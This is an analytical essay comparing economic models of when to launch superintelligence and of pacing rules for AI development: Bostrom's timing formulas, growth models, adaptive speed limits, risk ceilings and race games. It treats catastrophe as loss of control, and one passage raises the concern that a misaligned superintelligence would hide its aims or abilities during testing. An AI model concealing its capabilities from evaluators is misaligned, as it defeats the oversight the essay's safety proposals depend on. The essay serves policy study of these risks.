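If the risk starts at p₀, the best delay is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*), or zero if p₀ is below p*. The table shows p* and some of the resulting delays.

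| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

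(Bostrom prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the error, and the formula agrees with the reader.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk from launching hardly falls, some people die during the wait and little safety is gained. If it falls very fast, researchers soon finish most of the safety work. The longest delays are favoured at intermediate rates of progress, when each year brings a worthwhile improvement but the work takes many years.

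These figures treat every year of life as equally valuable. Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. The first is a 3% annual discount on later years, which makes a life of many centuries less valuable and so weakens the case for launching soon. The second is that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which strengthens that case. The third is that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

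| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | At once |
| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, later life twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once |
| Also, extra years matter less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to more than four years, although no fact about AI has changed. Bostrom says such adjustments do not overturn his basic result that most delays should be modest. His claim is fair when safety improves by 10% a year or more. When safety improves slowly, the best delay depends heavily on how people value distant years.

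### Quick development and a short pause

In a later model, Bostrom drops the assumption that developers can launch at any time, and separates the years before anyone can build the system from any pause between building and deploying it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for the next five years.

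Suppose a superintelligent system would normally arrive in five years, the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and safety improves by only 5% a year until then. If developers could go faster, the best plan for people alive today would be to build the system immediately and then pause for about 16 months, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That pause would cut the risk nearly in half.

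The case for haste depends on the windfall, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also requires that researchers can study the system safely before deployment. Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence would probably hide its aims or abilities. If so, the evidence could be least reliable during the months when researchers expect to learn the most.

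Bostrom says the models do not support any particular policy. A pause could come too early, drive work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause while it is ahead, because that pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. He also notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best even for everyone alive today.

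### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Häggström thinks this choice lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still spreading it. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Bostrom's paper, adds that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks it useful to work out what each voice implies. He also says governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka seems right, and the difference matters because even a small concern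 for the future changes the result a great deal.

Jan Kulveit objects that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to flourish, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. He adds that a good AI could explain the world to people who now understand little of the technology around them. The wish for the world to continue is harder for him to accommodate, and he concedes that it belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside.

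Häggström would also require informed consent. He accepts that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom doesn't address consent in the paper, but in the discussion he argues that one can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice, just as a doctor can explain an operation before the patient decides. His argument supports doing the calculation, but it isn't permission for a company or government to act on the result.

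Another reader notes that, according to a footnote, the probability of doom could also stand for the share of people who die. On this reading, the simplest model would justify killing just under 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that he meant the model only to show when life expectancy rises, and that later models value extra years differently. He adds that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology, even if the expected results are the same. The example still shows that average life expectancy can rise even when most people die.

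The threshold also depends on who benefits and how bad failure would be. One reader doubted that everyone would receive the new medicine. If only 1% of people gained the longer life, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to about 25%. Another reader feared permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the threshold would be about 49%.

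### Delay when future people count

The reader who corrected the table also tested a modest change in values, in which existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this change moves the launch from eight months away to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. With the same sacrifice, every launch in the first timing table comes at least four years later.

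Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival can use a similar formula. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder in which some other catastrophe could destroy humanity during the delay, and a safe superintelligence would end that danger. If h is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to h / (h + r). The only important change is that h replaces the much larger yearly chance that any one person dies.

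| What the delay puts at risk | Yearly chance | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The life of an average person alive now | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity's survival, if other dangers are high | 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| Humanity's survival, if other dangers are moderate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival, if other dangers are low | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

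All four rows start from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The 29-year delay is a severe sacrifice by the standards of the first row, because about half the people alive today would die before the launch.

A government that accepts both standpoints, and puts the other dangers at 0.1% a year, can rule out launching before eight months or after 29 years, because on both standpoints eight months is better than any earlier date and 29 years is better than any later one. Between those limits, launching earlier is better on one standpoint and worse on the other, so this comparison rules out none of the dates. The lower limit disappears if the government also accepts that later life would be twice as good and discounts it by 3% a year, since launching at once is then best for existing people.

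### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who maximises expected welfare by choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any year. Running it longer makes people richer if they survive. But as they become richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the planner should stop.

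Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year then cancels out the 10% growth.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility). With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. The planner stops earlier in the second case because no amount of wealth could make life more than one-sixth better than it is now.

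Bostrom, summarising Jones, notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly if the AI also reduces mortality. Cures and extinction both affect how long people live, so the planner can compare them without asking how much people value extra wealth.

Counting future generations doesn't necessarily make Jones's planner more cautious. In the simple version of the model, growth ends when the AI stops, so stopping makes all later generations poorer as well as safer. In Bostrom's model, delay only postpones the benefits, so counting future people favours waiting. It seems more realistic that some growth would continue without the AI and that safety would improve in the meantime. Tom Houlden has explored extensions of Jones's model that add both, and each reduces the losses from stopping for a while.

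### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on faster growth

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might favour faster technological progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the pace of progress affects the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. In its basic model, the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level.

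Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. Doubling the speed of progress raises that chance to about 78%. Stopping partway through would eventually lead to catastrophe, because even a small constant risk does so given enough time. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't lower the chance of survival.

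Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why technology might become safe. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so a sensible planner will spend more on safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself. The same effect of wealth makes Jones's planner stop the AI, but here growth funds the spending on safety. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

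The result for speed applies most clearly when all technologies accelerate together. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time. The hazard is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻². If k is 0.5, the hazards add up to 2 over all time and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If k is 1.5, they add up to infinity and catastrophe is certain. Many advocates of pacing fear this kind of imbalance, in which AI companies improve their systems faster than safety research or government oversight improves.

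Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks from progress itself. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when people first try it, trying it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never trying it avoids that risk. This may be true of superintelligence, since much of the danger comes from launching it. Their model therefore gives a good reason not to freeze technology in general, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence quickly.

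### Learning over time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. A planner maximises the discounted value of output minus expected damage. Industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it after a disaster. Society learns by waiting, so adoption should be gradual. It typically starts slowly and speeds up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

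Joshua Gans has a similar objective but assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology. Slow adoption then delays both the benefits and the discovery of problems. He finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

An invented example shows how much the source of learning matters. Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful, and that if it is harmful, people have a 20% chance each year of discovering the harm. If no harm appears, people become more confident that it is safe. In the second row, evidence comes only from use, and a tenth of the economy uses the technology, so the yearly chance of discovery is 2%.

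| Source of evidence | Chance of harm after 5 quiet years | Chance of harm after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 18% | 7% |
| Use by a tenth of the economy | 38% | 35% |
| Use, but nobody uses it | 40% | 40% |

Gans's argument seems strong for chatbots in offices, where a firm can notice a problem and change the software. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, because people would learn about the harm too late to respond. Bostrom's model falls between these cases because it relies on learning from building the system, but not from deploying it.

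### Recommendations that survive a change of assumptions

| Model | What it maximises | Reason to hurry | Reason to wait or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Life of people alive now, adjusted for quality | People die during the delay | Safety improves |
| Jones | Expected welfare | Growth and better medicine | Extinction becomes a greater loss as people get richer |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity's chance of long-run survival | Less time at dangerous levels of technology | Progress itself may be dangerous |
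| Acemoglu and Lensman | Discounted output minus damage | Higher output | Evidence arrives with time |
| Gans | Discounted benefits minus harm | Evidence arrives only with use | Harm may be irreversible |

No single launch date is best under every reasonable set of assumptions. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay ranges from zero to 51 years, depending on whose future counts, how people value distant years and how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. The other models do not give a better date, because they address growth or adoption and use different measures of value.

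Faster safety research remains a good choice across these models, provided it does not create new dangers or take too much from other things people value. In Bostrom's model, lower risk makes launching on any given date better, and this also holds for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Jones's planner also gains from safer AI. This does not determine when to launch, and better research can make the best delay either longer or shorter.

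People with very different values could agree to pause for a few months between building the system and deploying it if they thought the risk was 10% and falling quickly. Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year just after the system is built. For existing people who don't discount the future, waiting is then better than launching as long as the risk is above about 2%. If they discount the future by 3% a year and expect life after launch to be immeasurably better, the threshold rises to about 4.4%. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would wait at still lower risks.

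The agreement has limits. A person with only two years to live would want to launch once the risk was below about 29%. A rival might also deploy its own system during the pause. If researchers can learn nothing more without deploying the system, the risk does not fall while they wait. Launching is then better under Bostrom's formula at any risk below 97%, as before. Launching at once is also better under the formula for humanity's survival, because waiting would add other dangers without making the launch safer. A pause would make sense in this case only if someone might find a safer way to learn.

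## Speed limits, risk ceilings and plans that adapt to evidence

Every launch date in the timing models depends on numbers that nobody knows yet, such as how quickly safety research reduces risk. A government can take a first step without fixing a date now, decide in advance what evidence would make it speed up or slow down, and leave later steps open. Water engineers already plan this way, and several 2026 proposals would do something similar for AI.

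### First steps, signposts and triggers

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) tried out such a method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods. They first defined success, which included no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. They then estimated a "sell-by date" for each measure, after which it would no longer be enough. Using water more efficiently would work until some time between 2050 and 2070. Raising the lake's water level by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100, but it would be expensive and damage nature.

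When one measure reaches its limit, another can take over, so the possible plans look like a metro map with stations where planners can change lines. The finished plan lists what to do now and what will keep later measures possible, such as building regulations that leave room for a higher lake. It also names signposts, the quantities to watch, and triggers, the values at which the next measure begins. Later modelling suggested that the existing system might last about 50 years instead of 30, which under an adaptive plan is a reason to postpone the next measure without starting the plan again.

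Triggers have to come early because most measures take time to carry out. Some signposts are also hard to read. River floods vary so much from year to year that a trend can be hidden, while land use and sea level change gradually and are easier to follow. Signposts for AI have already given conflicting results. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models showed capabilities growing faster than before, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

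Experience with methods of this kind is also limited outside a few fields. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) finds that officials have been slow to adopt them and that the available guidance leans towards water management.

### The proposals of 2026

The July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP counts over 1,300 signatories and says the letter depends on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to pace development is a good response. IFP thinks the first has empirical support, but the other two rely more on qualitative arguments.

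IFP also complains that "pacing" is vague. In its own version of pacing, companies shift resources once they cross a risk threshold, which resembles a plan with triggers. One attraction is that people with different forecasts could agree on it. Someone who doubts that AI progress will speed up can accept a threshold they never expect anyone to reach.

The AI Futures Project made more specific proposals in August. It listed four options, with example values for each.

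| Option | Example value | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody is improving frontier models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computers |
| Only older models may do AI research | Training finished at least nine months ago | Which models do the research |
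| Risk ceiling | Below 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The AI Futures Project would use a pause as a stopgap because it is the easiest to set up. The Project considers the risk ceiling the best rule in principle, because a company could comply by making its systems safer instead of slowing development. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked.

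The example ceiling is also very loose, as the AI Futures Project admits. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Three AI companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%.

In November, OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead of risk. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reported that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts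 text, so better models have lower scores. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

However, perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. A company that reached the limit could turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its models might then get much better at carrying out tasks without getting better at predicting text, so the limit might change how companies build powerful AI without slowing them down.

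### A limit that rises with evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what kind of limit a regulator should set when a company may know more than the regulator does. In their model, the technology's level, which is how far the company has developed or deployed it, can rise or stay the same but never fall. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. People learn by doing, as the level rises, and by waiting. These two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been widely used for some time.

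The company is also too eager. If society gets v from the technology, the company gets g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0. The company therefore gains when society gains and loses when society loses, but it may capture more of the gains or escape some of the harm.

The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path. An adaptive speed limit is a maximum level for each date that depends on the evidence the regulator has by then. The limit never falls, and the company pays nothing as long as it stays within it. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose for that date if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence.

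A hypothetical example with one expansion shows why this works. The expansion is worth 100 to society if the technology is safe and −200 if it is harmful. The company would receive the full 100 but suffer only 50 of the harm. From its evidence, the regulator estimates a 0.2 chance of harm. The expansion's expected value to society is therefore 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the regulator allows it.

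Suppose the company also runs private tests, with an 80% chance of lowering its estimate of the risk to 0.075 and a 20% chance of raising it to 0.7. If the estimate rises, the company expects to lose 5 by expanding, so it doesn't expand, which spares society an expected loss of 110. The tests therefore raise society's expected value from 40 to 62.

An eager company holds back only when the evidence is bad enough to worry it, and society then has even more reason to hold back. The limit does not prevent every mistake, since a company whose tests put the risk at 0.5 would still expand although society would expect to lose 50. But the regulator could not have known that result, and its estimate of 40 already accounts for such cases.

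Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive limit. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan. Under the adaptive limit, society's expected outcome is at least that good however the company learns and however eager it is. Other rules can do worse. For example, a tax of 75 on the expansion would deter a company with no private tests, because it expects a profit of only 70, and society would lose the 40 it could have gained.

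The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. In the example of the two safety methods, it did not. Suppose the regulator adds a bonus of 10 for expanding. The company now expands even after a bad test, and society still gets its guaranteed 40. But when the time comes, the regulator has a reason to cancel the bonus, because cancelling it never makes society worse off and sometimes makes it better off. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives society the best guarantee and never gives the regulator such a reason to change it.

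Both theorems hold only if the company and society agree about which outcomes are good. A company that profits from surveillance has no reason to hold back just because surveillance harms everyone else. The model also has only one company, which cannot evade the limit, and no rival abroad. The regulator must also already know what it would do if it controlled the technology, and the government's advisers disagree about that. The theorems therefore support a particular form of limit but don't determine its level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be and who should set them.

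Their result gives some support to OpenAI's idea of raising a limit in steps as safeguards improve. They show that the result still holds when people can make a harmful technology safe over time, provided the regulator plans for this. It does not support using perplexity to measure the technology's level, because the theorems assume that the regulator can see the level and cap it.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

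A regulator could also limit the danger directly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examines what the regulator could then promise without knowing how much protection safety research provides. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of control, has two sources. State hazard comes from keeping a model in operation at its present capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. With F for capability and S for the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard at any moment is

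[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the total.

Slowing down increases the danger if people learn nothing in the extra time. Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month and step hazard totals 0.2 over the whole period.

| Path | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
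|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.38 | 32% |
| 30 months, nothing learned | 0.50 | 39% |
| 30 months, all hazards halved by research | 0.25 | 22% |

Gan finds the same effect with more realistic assumptions. Minimum shares for customers and safety research, similar to those the AI Futures Project proposed, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

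### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might promise the public that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling. It might also promise that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Gan uses a scenario built from the AI Futures Project's judgments to show that these promises can conflict.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. The ceiling for all companies together is 0.0492, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
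2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

The two promises look compatible if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, the 17.2 months becomes more than 30, and no rule can keep both promises. Rearranging the schedule would not help, because the company would already be learning as fast as it could throughout.

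How productive safety research must be depends heavily on the length of the lead. By the same calculation, it would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed if the deadline were six months, but only 32% as productive if an international agreement allowed a three-year delay.

These numbers are judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed and the 40% risk under regulation all come from the same AI Futures Project example, and Gan derives the productivity of safety research by treating that regulation as a 12-month pause. Many people would start with a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, with the same ceiling and research productivity, the final hazard would be only about 4.4 times the ceiling, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 6.2 months. The promises can still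 conflict, but how severely depends on estimates that nobody has been able to check.

### Learning first and catching up later

Gan also describes a policy called learn-then-replay that can keep both promises. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and holds capability constant. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the capability research that would have needed half of it a year earlier now needs only an eighth. The company then follows its full-speed development path exactly a year late and uses the remaining seven-eighths for more safety research.

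This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. The requirement is higher than 57% mainly because the ceiling must also cover step hazard, which requires one more halving. Between 57% and 69%, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor proved that none exists.

At 69%, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service at all until month 30, and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of learning would also leave an 8% risk, but customers would lose only 4.1% of the value over five years. Research into how well safety research works is therefore valuable.

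The scenario leaves little time to respond to a trigger. At full speed, capability rises slowly for a year, then climbs through the upper half of its range in the last three months. The hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months. If an inspectorate takes six months to set up, that work would have to begin by month 7, when there might be little to observe.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety. In Gan's scenario, an early pause usually does better because what researchers learn from it protects every later model. A 12-month pause devoted partly to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if it comes at the start. Waiting until month 9 is noticeably better only if research becomes three times as productive by then and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes obsolete. Even under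 those conditions, the later pause cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for the early one. That is a small gain, especially if the government might lose its chance to act while it waits.

Keeping hazard below the ceiling would not make development safe either. Hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower overall risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on total hazard would control the overall risk more directly.

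### Rivals who do not slow down

Gan models the rival only as a deadline. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) instead model a race in which the rival makes its own choices. In such a race, both sides can keep moving fast even when both would rather slow down.

Suppose two countries can each race or pace. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pace, 25% if only one races and 40% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins 90% of the time, and countries that make the same choice each win half the time. A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −1. The table shows one country's expected score.

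| Its choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.35 | −0.175 |
| Race | 0.425 | −0.10 |

Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get −0.10, when both could have had 0.35 by pacing. An agreement to pace would help both, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need a way to check on each other.

The result depends on values as well as military and technical facts. If a catastrophe were more than 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, each country would pace even if the other raced. But if losing to the rival were also as bad as winning is good, a catastrophe would have to be more than four times as bad for pacing to make sense. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could therefore disagree about whether to race.

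The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could pace for a while even if China did not. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security, without which China might steal the most capable models soon after they were built. These are good reasons to think a short period of pacing is possible, but they don't support pacing for much more than a year.

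A halt also carries a risk if computers keep accumulating while it lasts. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave so much unused computing power that AI would advance extremely fast once the agreement ended. In Gan's scenario, if step hazard grows only in proportion to speed, some catching up is harmless or even helpful, because the company spends less time at dangerous levels. But if very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, a pause followed by a surge could be worse than no pause.

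### Limits that several valuations can accept

All these rules are designed to work despite uncertainty about facts. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds whatever the company learns, and Gan's holds for every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. But Koh and Sanguanmoo give society a single score, v, and Gan takes the risk ceiling as given, so a rule can be robust to every unknown fact in its model and still be unacceptable to someone who values the outcomes differently.

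*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) defines deep uncertainty broadly, to include disagreement about how to value outcomes. Haasnoot and colleagues compared three outlooks on the IJsselmeer, one favouring government control, one the environment and equality, and one free markets and technology. Each led to a different preferred path through the century, but more efficient water use was an acceptable first step under all three. Agreeing on a first step was easier there than it is for AI, because saving water leaves nearly every later measure available.

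Gan allows for such disagreement by reporting risk and the value of services separately. The table shows the results if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, serve some customers | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Learn for 12 months, serve most customers later | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
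| Learn for 12 months, serve nobody until the end | 2% | 13% | 100% |

The policy with a 9% risk is worse than the 7.5-month policy on both risk and five-year services, so a government that cares only about those two things can drop it. If services over the first two years also count, the two policies can't be ranked, but only because of a one-percentage-point difference.

Compared with the 7.5-month policy, the most cautious one reduces risk by 6 percentage points but gives up 8.9 points of services. The cautious policy is better if a catastrophe is at least 1.5 times as bad as losing all AI services for five years, which almost everyone would accept. Deaths during the extra 4.5 months of delay count against it. At the daily rate Bostrom cites, about 23 million people would die in that time, or 0.3% of everyone alive. If a loss of control would kill everyone, that is still much smaller than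 the expected loss from a 6% chance of everyone dying, so the cautious policy is better from both the person-affecting and impersonal standpoints. If all the risks were a thirtieth as large, the difference in risk would be only 0.2 percentage points, and the better policy could depend on the standpoint.

The expansion example shows how a limit could be acceptable on several valuations. Suppose some advisers score the harm at −200, as before, and others score it at −600. If the only choice is whether to allow the expansion, allowing it is better on the milder valuation when the chance of harm is below 1/3, and on the stricter one when the chance is below 1/7.

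| Chance of harm | Milder valuation | Stricter valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | Allow | Allow |
| Between 1/7 and 1/3 | Allow | Forbid |
| Above 1/3 | Forbid | Forbid |

The regulator needs a trigger, the chance of harm below which it will allow the expansion. A trigger outside the range from 1/7 to 1/3 would be worse on both valuations than one inside it. Among the triggers in that range, none is worse than another on both valuations, and the regulator cannot tell from the evidence which is best. If the advisers also disagree about the chance of harm, they can all support the expansion only when their highest estimate is below 1/7, and all oppose it only when their lowest is above 1/3.

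The advisers can still agree that there should be a limit. Without one, the company would expand whenever the chance of harm was below 2/3. Suppose every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the company knows no more than the regulator. On the milder valuation, even the strictest trigger, 1/7, prevents an average loss of 16.7 points from harmful expansions and gives up only 5.4 points from good ones. On the stricter valuation, even the loosest trigger, 1/3, is better than no limit. The advisers could therefore vote on a trigger between 1/7 and 1/3, and the losing side would still be better off by its own valuation than with no limit.
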